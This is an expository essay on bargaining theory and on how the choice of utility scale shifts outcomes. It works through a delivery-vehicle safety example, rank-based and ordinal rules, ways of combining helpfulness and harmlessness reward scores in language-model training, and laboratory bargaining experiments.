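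A residents' group that counts accidents would be indifferent to how often anyone tosses the coin. The operator might care, because a single toss gives it all of the benefit or none, and the calculation assumes that it is indifferent to this risk. The deal would also be harder to enforce than one with a fixed setting. If the toss selects the fast setting, the vehicle is no more reliable than it was with the old controller, and the licence holder loses nothing by withdrawing from the deal.

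### When an agreement can be worse than none

In the coin toss, the worst result for the safety party is a vehicle as unreliable as the old one. Roth and Rothblum's exception, in which risk aversion helps a bargainer, applies only when an agreement can turn out worse than that. In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) tested the models' predictions about risk aversion, including this exception, in three experiments. They found support for the predictions but caution that the effects may be comparatively small at the payoffs they used.

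The vehicle example shows why the direction can reverse. Suppose a supplier offers a cautious and a fast version of a new controller, and the parties can bargain only over the probability w of installing the cautious version. The cautious version fails on 0.1% of missions and gives the operator no benefit. The fast version fails on 20% and gives the operator the full benefit of 1. If the parties reach no agreement, they keep the old controller, which fails on 10% of missions and gives the operator no benefit.

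Set the safety party's utility at 0 for the fast version and 1 for the cautious one, and let v be its utility for the old controller. The gains over disagreement are w − v for the safety party and 1 − w for the operator. They always add up to 1 − v, which is also the largest gain either party could get, so both rules divide it equally and choose

w = (1 + v)/2.

A concave encoding raises v, since it describes a party that puts a high value on keeping the old controller for certain rather than taking a gamble that might leave it with something worse. Disagreement is then less of a threat to that party, so the operator has to offer a better chance of the cautious version. A convex encoding lowers v and weakens the party's position.

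| Safety party's scale | v | Chance of the cautious version | Overall failures per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of success | 0.530 | 77% | 47.7 |
| Success probability | 0.503 | 75% | 50.5 |
| Nines | 0.131 | 57% | 87.5 |
| Odds | 0.005 | 50% | 100.0 |

This order is the reverse of the one for single settings, where the safety party did best with odds and nines and worst with the logarithm of success. With odds, the overall failure rate is now exactly what it would have been without an agreement. If the fast version failed on 30% of missions, a safety party bargaining in nines would accept a lottery with an overall failure rate of 12.2%. The lottery would clearly raise its average number of nines, but its next mission would be more likely to fail than without an agreement.

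## Using ranks instead of scales

All the disputes so far have been about the distances between the safety party's numbers. A rule that used only the order of those numbers would avoid these disputes, because it would choose the same setting whichever encoding the safety party used.

### Ranking five thousand designs

Engineers often have several costs to keep down and no agreed way to trade one against another. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, treat each cost as a player and use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to choose a compromise. To show how this can go wrong, they computed both costs in a standard two-input, two-cost test problem for 5,000 designs sampled uniformly from the input space. The rule selected a design near the middle of the efficient ones. Then they took the logarithm of the first cost. The same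 designs remained efficient, because a logarithm preserves order, but the frontier changed shape and the rule selected a different design, which was better on the first cost and worse on the second.

The vehicle example predicts this direction, since taking the logarithm of a cost is like bargaining in nines.

Their remedy is to replace each cost with the design's rank among the sampled designs and apply the bargaining rule to the ranks. They call this the copula version, after the statistical term for what remains of a joint distribution once each variable is expressed as a rank. First place on every cost becomes the ideal point, and last place on every cost becomes the disagreement point. In the example, both players get roughly their 1,200th best design out of 5,000, and no increasing transformation of either cost changes this result.

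The rank-based choice also favoured the first cost and was almost the same as the choice on the logarithmic scale. Many of the 5,000 designs had a first cost close to the minimum, so a small improvement there moves a design past many others. Ranks therefore stretch that end of the scale much as a logarithm does. This makes ranking an encoding too, but the sample of designs determines its shape rather than the party.

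### Tuning a network with eight objectives

Binois and colleagues also tuned a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They chose six settings, including the number of filters in each layer and the number of passes through the training data. The eight objectives were accuracy and cross-entropy (a measure of error) on the training, validation and test data, plus training time and prediction time. Of the 150 configurations their searches covered, 94 were efficient, so ruling out the inefficient ones removed only a little more than a third.

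The ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky rule favoured a network that was quicker to train and run but had slightly worse accuracy and error. The rank version favoured a somewhat slower, more accurate network. Most configurations performed nearly as well as the best one, so a small loss of accuracy moved a network down many places in the ranking, while the fastest networks ranked at the very top for speed.

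Binois and colleagues call the rank version "clearly a better choice" for this problem, partly because its ranks are much more even across the eight objectives. The rank version maximises evenness of ranks, so this result is expected. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra time depends on what the network is for.

In another experiment, they fitted a simulation of a building's occupants to nine target values, such as heating energy and hours of sleep. Before applying either version, they took the logarithm of each squared error to bring out differences among small errors. A transformation of this kind had changed the ordinary rule's choice in their first example. Here they judged the two versions equally good, although the chosen simulations differed substantially on several targets, including the time occupants spent asleep and out of the house.

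### What the sample decides

A drawback of using ranks, which Binois and colleagues acknowledge, is that the solution depends on how the designs are sampled. When they drew the 5,000 designs from a distribution concentrated towards one corner, the rank-based choice moved slightly, while the ordinary choice did not move. Eight other input distributions gave fairly similar rank-based choices. However, they warn that describing an input by its logarithm could lead to very different results. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021) repeat in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* that ranks make the solution depend on how the problem is parameterised.

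For the delivery vehicle, the rank-based choice depends heavily on which caution settings are sampled. The safety party and the operator rank the settings in opposite orders, so the choice is always the median setting in the sample. Spacing the test settings evenly in success probability gives t = 0.5, while spacing them evenly in nines gives 99% reliability. The table compares these choices with the ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when only the safety party uses the scale in question.

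| Scale | Ranks, with settings evenly spaced on this scale: failures per 1,000 | Kalai–Smorodinsky, with the safety party on this scale: failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Normal-noise margin | 14.4 | 32.1 |
| Nines | 10.0 | 28.2 |
| Odds | 2.0 | 10.0 |

In every row but the first, the spacing of the sample moves the outcome further than the encoding did. Binois and colleagues argue that sampling is hard to abuse because it affects all the objectives at once, but in the vehicle example this makes the problem worse. Spacing the settings evenly in nines gives the safety party a convex scale, which helps it, and the operator a concave one, which hurts it, so both effects favour the safety party. Their stronger argument is that someone who wants to favour one objective has to sample heavily around its best designs, and nobody knows in advance where those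 are when the simulation is expensive. This protection disappears when the only choice is a single caution setting, because everyone already knows which settings are best for each objective.

### Padding a menu of five

With a short list of policies, one can work out the rank-based choice by hand. A policy's score for each party is the number of policies on the menu that are no better for that party, counting the policy itself. The rank-based choice is the policy for which the lower of its two scores is highest. Binois and colleagues' rule takes this form when the number of designs is finite.

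Suppose the menu has five caution settings. The middle one, t = 0.5, scores 3 for both parties, and every other setting scores 2 or less for one of them, so t = 0.5 wins. Now add two badly designed controllers, F and G.

| Policy | Failures per 1,000 | Operator's benefit | Scores among five (safety, operator) | Scores among seven (safety, operator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 1 | 0 | 5, 1 | 7, 1 |
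| t = 0.75 | 26 | 0.25 | 4, 2 | 6, 2 |
| t = 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.50 | 3, 3 | 5, 3 |
| t = 0.25 | 75 | 0.75 | 2, 4 | 4, 6 |
| t = 0 | 100 | 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 7 |
| F | 80 | 0.60 | | 3, 5 |
| G | 90 | 0.55 | | 2, 4 |

The setting t = 0.25 is both safer and more useful than F or G, so neither party has any reason to want them. Adding them still moves the choice from t = 0.5 to t = 0.25, and the vehicle then fails on 75 missions in a thousand instead of about 50. The operator ranks F and G between t = 0.5 and t = 0.25, so the step between those two settings is now worth three places to the operator instead of one, while it is still worth one to the safety party. When applied to success probabilities, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose t = 0.5 with or without F and G.

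The safety party could use the same trick with two controllers that are worse than t = 0.75 in both respects. Deleting the dominated policies before ranking would stop these tricks, but not the subtler one of adding efficient policies. For example, adding t = 0.9 and t = 0.95 to the original five leaves all seven policies efficient and moves the choice to t = 0.75.

### Why two parties have no purely ordinal rule

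A rule that ignores the menu uses only the set of utility pairs and the disagreement point, as Nash's does. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that, for two parties, no such rule can be ordinal and also give both a strict gain over disagreement. *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* (Safra and Samet, 2004) sketches his proof, and the vehicle example is a concrete version of it.

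On the probability scale, setting t gives the safety party a normalised gain of t and the operator 1 − t. Square the safety party's gain, and replace the operator's gain g with 1 − (1 − g)². Both functions are increasing, and both leave 0 and 1 where they were. Setting t now gives the parties

t² and 1 − t².

These two gains also add up to 1, so the frontier is the same straight line as before, and disagreement is still worth zero to both parties. Since the rule receives the same inputs, it must return the same pair of gains. If that pair is (0.5, 0.5), the chosen policy moves from t = 0.5 to t = 0.707, even though neither party's ranking has changed.

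In general, the pair (x, 1 − x) belongs to setting x before the transformation and to setting √x after it. These settings are the same only when x is 0 or 1, so an efficient ordinal rule must choose one of the extremes, where one party gains nothing. The only points off the frontier that the transformation leaves unchanged are the disagreement point, where neither party gains anything, and the ideal point, which the parties cannot reach. The result extends beyond the vehicle example because changing one party's scale can turn any continuous two-party frontier into this straight line.

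Any workable rule for two parties therefore needs some information beyond their rankings. Zhang and Zhang, who cite the economist Martin Shubik on this point, propose using the logical relations between the parties' demands. In their example, a husband wants a new car and, less urgently, a holiday at home. His wife wants, in order of importance, an overseas trip, a new kitchen and no borrowing. They cannot take two holidays, and the car and the overseas trip together would require a loan. Each can have their first choice if both give up their least important demand, and the couple can work this out without saying how much more the car matters than the holiday.

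### What a finite menu makes possible

The rank-based rule chose t = 0.5 from the menu of five, which gave both parties a strict gain and depended only on their rankings. This doesn't contradict Shapley, because his argument needs a transformation that moves every point on the frontier but leaves the frontier itself unchanged. No such transformation exists with five policies, because an increasing function that maps five numbers onto the same five numbers leaves each one unchanged. Any increasing rescaling that changes a party's utilities therefore changes the set of utility pairs, but one can still identify the party's third-best policy.

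Finite menus often produce ties. If the vehicle had four settings, two would tie for the middle, and the rule would need a coin toss or some other tie-break. Tossing a fair coin requires no scale. But if the parties may use lotteries with any odds they like, the menu becomes infinite again, and their rankings of those lotteries determine von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which an arbitrator who knows the rankings can use as a scale.

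Adding more settings to the menu doesn't solve the problem either. As the number of settings rises from eleven to a hundred to a thousand, the rank-based choice converges, but the point it converges to depends on how the settings are spaced.

### Three parties

With three parties, an ordinal rule can be efficient and treat everyone alike without any information about the menu. One such rule first appeared in a 1982 book by Shubik, and Kıbrıs (2004) calls it the Shapley–Shubik rule in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*.

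Suppose three districts share a fixed number of hours of engineering work on their delivery vehicles. Each district cares only about its own failure rate, which falls linearly from 100 per thousand missions if it gets no hours to 1 per thousand if it gets all the hours. If the districts don't reach an agreement, none of them gets any hours.

1. Find three deals, each of which leaves one district with nothing and divides all the hours between the other two. Choose them so that each district gets the same amount from both of the deals that include it. Here every deal is half and half, which gives the levels (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). All three districts cannot have half at once.
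2. Find three new deals, each of which gives one district its level from step 1 and divides the remaining hours between the other two, again so that each district's two amounts match. The district with the fixed level has half, and the others get a quarter each. The new levels are (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which leave some hours unused.
3. Repeat with the new levels. One district has a quarter, and the others get 3/8 each. The next round gives 5/16.

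The sequence 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16, ... converges to 1/3, the solution. Each step requires checking only whether a district finds two deals equally good and whether any hours are left over. Neither check depends on the scale a district uses to express its preferences.

Each step also has exactly one answer, as *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) shows for three-party problems in general. In the first step, party 1's amount determines what party 3 gets in its deal with party 1. It also determines what is left for party 2 in the deal between parties 1 and 2, and therefore what party 3 gets in its deal with party 2. As party 1's amount rises, party 3's amount from the deal with party 2 minus its amount from the deal with party 1 rises steadily from negative to positive, so the two amounts are equal exactly once.

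If district 1 switches to measuring safety in odds while the other districts keep using probability, its share of the hours rises from a third to 49.5% under the Nash solution and to 87% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Its share stays at a third under the Shapley–Shubik rule.

With two parties, the same procedure does not converge. Leaving one party with nothing gives the other all the hours, so the first step produces the ideal point, where each has all the hours. The second step leads back to the disagreement point, and the sequence alternates between these two points forever. Safra and Samet trace Shapley's negative result to this failure.

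### More parties, and the axioms

If four districts share the hours, the levels run 1/3, 2/9, 7/27 and approach 1/4. But in 2000 Yves Sprumont gave an example of a four-party problem in which a step has several answers. Safra and Samet prove that at least one answer always exists. If the current levels are jointly feasible, their rule gives each party the smallest amount it gets under any of the answers; otherwise, it gives each party the largest. Finding the smallest or largest amount requires only an order, so the rule remains ordinal. Safra and Samet also prove that the sequence still converges to an efficient agreement.

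Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, found another extension and varied one part of it to obtain a continuum of rules, all ordinal, efficient and symmetric. An arbitrator with six parties therefore needs some further principle to choose among infinitely many acceptable ordinal rules, whereas no such rule exists for two parties.

For three parties, Kıbrıs supplies such a principle. No rule satisfies all four of Nash's axioms once scale invariance is strengthened to cover all increasing transformations. Kıbrıs keeps efficiency and symmetry but weakens contraction independence. His version requires the choice to stay the same when other options disappear, provided that all the deals used in the construction remain available. The Shapley–Shubik rule is the only ordinal rule that meets these conditions.

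One of Kıbrıs's examples shows why the weakening is necessary. Three parties divide 24 units, and the solution is 8 each. Then some agreements that are bad for party 1 become impossible, including the one that gives party 1 nothing and the others 12 each. If party 1 gets nothing and the others split equally, they can now get at most 10 each. The division of 8 each is still available and still maximizes the Nash product, but party 1's share under the Shapley–Shubik rule rises above 9. Kıbrıs finds this intuitive because the other two have lost part of what they could achieve without party 1.

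Vidal-Puga's model gives the rule some support as a prediction. Two parties reach a provisional agreement, the third makes a counter-offer to one of them, and anyone left out of a deal can usually ask to renegotiate. As the number of permitted rounds grows, the outcome approaches the Shapley–Shubik solution. It is the only equilibrium outcome under two assumptions about what indifferent parties do. One is that if the third party does not care which of the other two it approaches, it makes the choice that hurts the first proposer most.

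Ignoring scales can waste resources. Kıbrıs points out that when three parties divide a single good, the Shapley–Shubik rule always prescribes equal shares. Suppose district 1's vehicles have one serious fault that is easy to fix, so the district gets nine tenths of its possible improvement from the first tenth of the hours, while the other districts still improve in proportion to the hours they receive. The Nash solution gives district 1 a tenth of the hours, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about a nineteenth, and the Shapley–Shubik rule a third. Compared with the Nash solution, the Shapley–Shubik rule moves 23% of all the hours from districts where they would prevent many failures to one where they prevent few.

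### Bending a scale on purpose

Binois and colleagues mention another reason to prefer ranks. In a less cooperative setting, a player could transform its objective to influence the outcome, and people may do this unintentionally when they compare objectives of different kinds.

Economists study the deliberate version with distortion games. Each party reports a utility function, an arbitrator applies a bargaining rule to the reports, and the parties judge the result by their true utilities. In the tariff negotiation, where everyone knows the rankings, both sides report their least concave utility functions, so the reports don't depend on their real attitudes to risk.

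When there are several goods and the parties' rankings are not public, the parties can misstate their rankings as well as the curvature of their utility functions. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) considers two parties who must report concave utility functions, under a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. He shows that one equilibrium is the division a market would produce, subject to a constraint, if both parties had equal incomes and acted on their true preferences. The division can therefore reflect what each party really wants even when both lie.

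These results allow only concave reports, and a safety party that bargains in nines or odds violates that restriction. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removes it for the Nash rule. If the two reports produce a non-convex set, a coin toss decides which party gets everything. In his example, party 1's true utility is the square root of its share, and party 2's is its share. Honest reports would give party 1 a third of the goods. If the parties may report only concave functions, party 1 gets half. With no restriction, party 1 can get any share from a quarter to a half in equilibrium.

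The party that commits to a report first can choose from that range. On a convex set, the Nash rule always gives each party at least half of its largest reported gain. A party can therefore choose the share it wants and report a function that assigns exactly half its maximum to that share. The other party must then concede at least that share or face the coin toss, so it will concede if it prefers the result to the toss. If party 2 commits first, party 1 can end up with as little as a quarter.

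Gómez's condition for an equilibrium with a definite agreement is that both parties like the agreement at least as much as the coin toss. If the safety party cares about a single mission and the operator about expected benefit, only t = 0.5 satisfies this for the delivery vehicle. If the safety party reports odds and the operator reports its benefit honestly, the set is non-convex, and the safety party gains nothing because the coin toss gives the same failure rate as t = 0.5. The safety party was tempted to use odds because the arbitrator was willing to choose a single setting from a non-convex set.

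Ranks remove the temptation without the threat of a coin toss, provided everyone knows how each party orders the policies. That is a safe assumption for reliability. But the parties would instead try to change which policies are on the list. In the example with five settings, the operator got a less cautious vehicle by adding two bad controllers to the list, without misreporting anything. An arbitrator who uses ranks therefore has to decide who may propose policies, and how many, before anyone ranks them.

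## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness scores in language models

To train a language model to be both helpful and harmless, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is more helpful or less harmful, and fit scores to their choices. They then train the model to produce answers whose scores add up to a high total. Developers don't measure gains from a disagreement point or compare them with an ideal, so this is not Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining. However, a nonlinear rescaling of one of the scores can still change which answer has the highest total.

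*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes weighted addition as the usual way to combine several such scores. Unlike the bargaining rules, a weighted sum depends even on each score's unit.

### A score in log-odds

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its first step produces a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. Developers commonly fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

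p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Solving for the scores gives

r(y) − r(y′) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

so the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer. This is the log-odds scale from the delivery vehicle, with "wins a comparison" in place of "completes a mission". A lead of 2.2 means winning 90% of the time.

The comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding the same number to all of those scores changes no prediction, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero.

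In the second step, developers train the language model to raise its expected score, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/γ), where r is the answer's score and γ is the strength of the penalty. The trained model is therefore a lottery over answers whose odds depend on the differences between scores.

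### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, ask which increasing transformation developers should apply to the score. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an answer is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is its score and r_ref is the reference answer's score.

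Suppose the aim is a model that behaves like the starting model with its bad answers filtered out. By Bayes' rule, that model's probability for each answer is proportional to the starting probability times the probability that the answer is good. Training multiplies by exp(u/γ), where u is whatever score the developers use. With γ = 1 the two match if

u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

The difference is large near the top of the scale. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by 1.01.

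For several properties, Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores. The sum is the log-probability that the answer is good on every count, provided that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgements on different counts are independent. (It is also the logarithm of a Nash product with disagreement probabilities of zero.)

In the paper's example, two answers tie under raw addition. One beats each reference 90% of the time, and the other beats one reference 99% of the time and the other reference 45%. Making the second answer slightly more lopsided produces a reversal.

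| | Balanced answer | Very helpful, somewhat harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the helpfulness reference | 90% | 99.5% |
| Chance of beating the harmlessness reference | 90% | 40% |
| Sum of raw scores | 4.39 | 4.89 |
| Sum of transformed scores | −0.21 | −0.92 |
| Chance of being good on both counts | 81% | 39.8% |

Raising helpfulness from 90% to 99.5% multiplies its odds by 22, while lowering harmlessness from 90% to 40% divides its odds by 13.5. Adding the raw scores therefore ranks the harmful answer first, although it gains 9.5 percentage points on helpfulness and loses 50 on harmlessness.

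For this pair of answers, it matters little whether the two judgements are independent. However they are related, the balanced answer is good on both counts at least 80% of the time, and the other answer at most 40%.

Changing the weights does not repair raw addition. The balanced answer beats this rival only if helpfulness gets less than 46% of the weight. The rival's mirror image beats the harmlessness reference 99.5% of the time and the helpfulness reference 40%. The balanced answer beats that one only if harmlessness gets less than 46%. Since the weights sum to 100%, no pair of weights puts the balanced answer ahead of both. On the log-odds scale, it lies inside the straight line between the two lopsided answers, which is the same inward bend that made a coin toss attractive for the vehicle.

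The log-sigmoid sum also depends on a choice, that of the reference answers. Suppose a developer replaces the harmlessness reference with a much worse answer, so that both candidates' odds of beating it are twenty times higher. Their chances of beating it become 99.4% and 93.0%, and their chances of being good on both counts become 89.5% and 92.6%, which puts the harmful answer ahead. Under raw addition, the new reference would not affect the ranking, because it moves both candidates' scores by the same amount. It affects the log-sigmoid ranking because the logarithm of the sigmoid is nearly straight below the reference and nearly flat above it, so the difference in harmlessness counts for less when both answers are well above the reference.

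### What the training runs found

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's public collections of human comparisons, with about 44,000 examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For each collection, they trained a small reward model on half the examples and kept the other half for training the language model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For the baseline, they tried nine weightings of the raw scores and reported the best, which makes the comparison fair.

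They tested each way of combining the scores with two methods. The first was RLHF at several penalty strengths, and the second was drawing up to 191 answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest combined score. The second method involves no training, so it isolates the effect of how the scores combine. With a single score and a fixed reference for each prompt, applying any increasing transformation would not change which answer this method picks. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to a larger reward model not used in the training.

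The transformed sum won more often in both tests, and under RLHF it did so at every distance from the starting model. Far from the starting model, the raw sum's results got worse as training exploited flaws in the reward models. Answers chosen using the transformed sum also had more similar helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

The transformed sum is designed to raise nearly the same quantity that "better on both counts" measures, so I expect it to do well on that measure. The runs that trained on one property at a time are stronger evidence. The transformed score did better in those runs too, both on the larger reward model and when a separate language model judged the responses. Training on the raw harmlessness score made the model tell people to see a therapist or a lawyer, and training on the raw helpfulness score made it write lists, but the transformation reduced both tendencies.

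An ablation on helpfulness shows that the results depend heavily on the reference. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference. Applying the log-sigmoid with the reference fixed at zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw score.

### Logit or identity

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give a more general treatment in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which Wang and colleagues cite for its argument that utilities should be bounded. The paper starts from p, the probability that a person prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer. The training objective is the average of Ψ(p), where Ψ is any non-decreasing function, minus a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the starting model.

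If Ψ is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If Ψ is the identity, the objective is the probability of being preferred, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call the method IPO.

When Bradley–Terry holds, every increasing Ψ ranks the answers the same way, and the choice of Ψ affects only how far training shifts probability towards the better ones. The table shows the size of this shift for a model that starts with two equally likely answers. The penalties are set so that the two methods agree when 60% of people prefer the first answer.

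| People who prefer the first answer | Trained model gives it: logit | Trained model gives it: identity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 83.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 87.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 88.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 88.4% |

When preferences are unanimous, the logit is infinite, and the model never gives the second answer, however strong the penalty. The identity function is at most 1, so the penalty still affects how often the model gives that answer.

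This problem is worse in real datasets, which often contain only a few judgements per pair. If 80% of people prefer an answer and a developer asks three of them, all three will prefer it 51% of the time. DPO then treats the preference as certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because its reward models fail to reach the infinite scores needed to fit unanimous data. Their experiments used three or four abstract actions and no language model. With three actions in a consistent order, DPO settled on a single action at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when the penalty was strong.

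If people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, Ψ can also change how answers are ranked. Suppose answer A beats one rival 99.9% of the time and another 30% of the time, while answer B beats each of them 80% of the time. A has higher average log-odds than B (3.03 against 1.39) but a lower average win rate (65% against 80%).

An average win rate is close to a Borda count, the voting rule that scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it. As with the rank-based rule, adding weak answers to the comparison set can change the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled Bradley–Terry training can also implicitly apply a Borda-like rule. Developers may therefore be using one without having chosen it.

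*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) also applies a general Ψ to preference probabilities, but its "Nash solution" is an equilibrium strategy in a game between two policies and is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution.

### Bending one score

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) later tried a different transformation in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They borrowed the shape of their function from economics, where extra consumption matters enormously to the starving and hardly at all to the rich. Below a threshold, they multiply the score's shortfall by a penalty factor. Above it, the transformed score grows only logarithmically. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the same Anthropic data and transformed only the harmlessness score.

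Leaving out ties, a larger Gemma model rated the new model's answers more harmless than those from plain addition 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%. Removing the extra penalty below the threshold badly reduced helpfulness, because the model began to avoid answering.

They searched over settings and chose a threshold of zero, a penalty factor of two and a logarithm above the threshold. This threshold may not carry over to another reward model, because zero has no fixed meaning on a Bradley–Terry score. Wang and colleagues reject a constant reference for the same reason.

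Under these settings, if we measure both scores from the reference answers, bending harmlessness alone gives the balanced answer 3.36 and the harmful one 4.48, an unexpectedly wider gap than under raw addition. The harmful answer is just below the threshold, so the penalty lowers its score only slightly, while the logarithm removes much of the balanced answer's credit for being harmless. Bending both scores in the same way gives 2.32 and 1.03, which ranks the balanced answer first.

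*Projection Optimization* (2025) combines rewards through a weighted p-norm, where p controls how far the combination departs from ordinary addition. At p = 1 the rewards are added, and as p goes to minus infinity only the worst reward counts. In that limit, the balanced answer scores 2.20 and the other answer scores −0.41. Like the min–max rule for the vehicle, this approach requires the developer to decide which level of harmlessness corresponds to which level of helpfulness.

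### Where bargaining rules do appear

Some recent papers cite the bargaining rules but apply them to things other than the scores of several reward models. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) bases its weights on an idea it credits to Kalai and Smorodinsky, that people should count for more if they give up more by joining a shared plan instead of following one made for them alone. Working out those individual plans would take a lot of computation, so the method instead gives more weight to people whose requirements are harder to satisfy, then adds the weighted scores. Even without this substitution, the idea differs from the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule because it measures each sacrifice as a difference in utility, without dividing by the person's largest possible gain.

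*Beyond Predictions* (2025) uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula on expected rewards for a bank, a loan applicant and a regulator choosing among lending decisions. The researchers wrote those reward functions by hand, so they chose the shape of each party's scale. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) maximises a Nash product of improvements in several training losses, and an earlier, competitive phase of training sets the disagreement point. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) applies Nash bargaining to assigning credit within a single response.

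Nash-MTL, which bargains over each training step, has the clearest measurements on language models. The parties are the objectives, and each objective's gain is how much the step would improve it. Over one small step, a nonlinear rescaling of an objective's average score is approximately linear, so it acts as a change of unit and doesn't affect the Nash solution. Rescaling each answer's score nonlinearly before averaging can change the result, because it changes which answers raise the average.

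Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared Nash-MTL with eight other methods, including plain weighted addition. In their main test, on mathematics problems with accuracy, brevity and clarity as the objectives, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. On a small Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell at least ten percentage points from its peak under Nash-MTL and nearly all the other methods, while brevity and clarity improved. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, while weighted addition lost accuracy.

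Part of their explanation is a formula for small training steps. An objective improves if its score tends to rise with the combined score across the answers the model currently gives, and worsens if its score tends to fall as the combined score rises. For a model that gives only the two candidate answers from the table, harmlessness falls as the raw sum rises, so training on the raw sum makes the model more harmful, but harmlessness rises with the log-sigmoid sum, so training on that sum makes the model less harmful.

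## Laboratory bargaining over lottery tickets

The examples so far used a formula to choose the policy. Experimenters have also observed people bargaining, mostly students playing for small sums, and the agreements shifted with changes that have no effect under either bargaining rule. These experiments test the theory's least demanding claim, that changing the unit of one party's utility does not change the agreement. None of them tests a nonlinear change of scale, such as a switch to nines or odds.

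### Chips worth one cent and two cents

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, paid 60 male undergraduates a dollar each to take part and seated them in pairs across a table. Each pair then had something more to divide and got none of it if they couldn't agree.

Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs divided a dollar under a rule that one player could take at most 60 cents, and they all split it equally too. The cap lowers that player's ideal value, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the capped player 37.5 cents and the other 62.5. The Nash rule still gives each player 50 cents, because the equal split remains available.

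The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, this is the first problem in different units, so both rules give each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents and 30 cents. All ten pairs gave 20 chips to the player who got 2 cents per chip and 40 to the other, so each player received 40 cents. Each pair earned 10 cents less in total than it would have from an equal division of the chips. Nydegger and Owen concluded that the players were comparing their gains with each other's, which has no meaning under scale invariance.

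Even if utility is not proportional to money, 40 cents each cannot be the Nash solution when both players have the same smooth, increasing utility function for money. From that split, moving one chip from the 1-cent player to the 2-cent player would raise the 2-cent player's money by 5% and cut the other's by 2.5%, which would raise the Nash product. For 40 cents each to be the Nash solution, the 1-cent player would have to be twice as sensitive as the 2-cent player to a given percentage change in money, and this would have to hold in all ten pairs.

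The Nash rule is meant to apply to people whose utilities differ. According to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, experiments that assumed everyone had the same utility function did not persuade game theorists.

### Dividing chances instead of money

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, introduced the binary lottery game, which avoids this problem. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own prize, so a player with 40 tickets wins the prize with probability 0.4 and otherwise gets nothing. If the players don't agree on a division before time runs out, neither wins anything.

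If a player's utility is 1 for winning the prize and 0 for winning nothing, the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of holding 40 of the 100 tickets is 0.4 by definition. This holds whatever the size of the prize or the player's attitude to risk, because every possible agreement gives each player a lottery between the same two results. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to measure attitudes to risk.

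Increasing a player's prize changes only the unit of that player's utility, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both predict that each player gets 50 tickets, whatever the prizes are. They also predict that it makes no difference whether the players know each other's prizes.

The players sat at isolated computer terminals and exchanged typed messages and proposals with anonymous opponents. Each played four games in random order, against a different opponent each time. Both prizes were $1 in two of the games. In the other two, player 1's prize was $1.25 and player 2's was $3.75. One game with each set of prizes limited player 2 to 60 tickets. In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, and in the other eight each player knew only their own.

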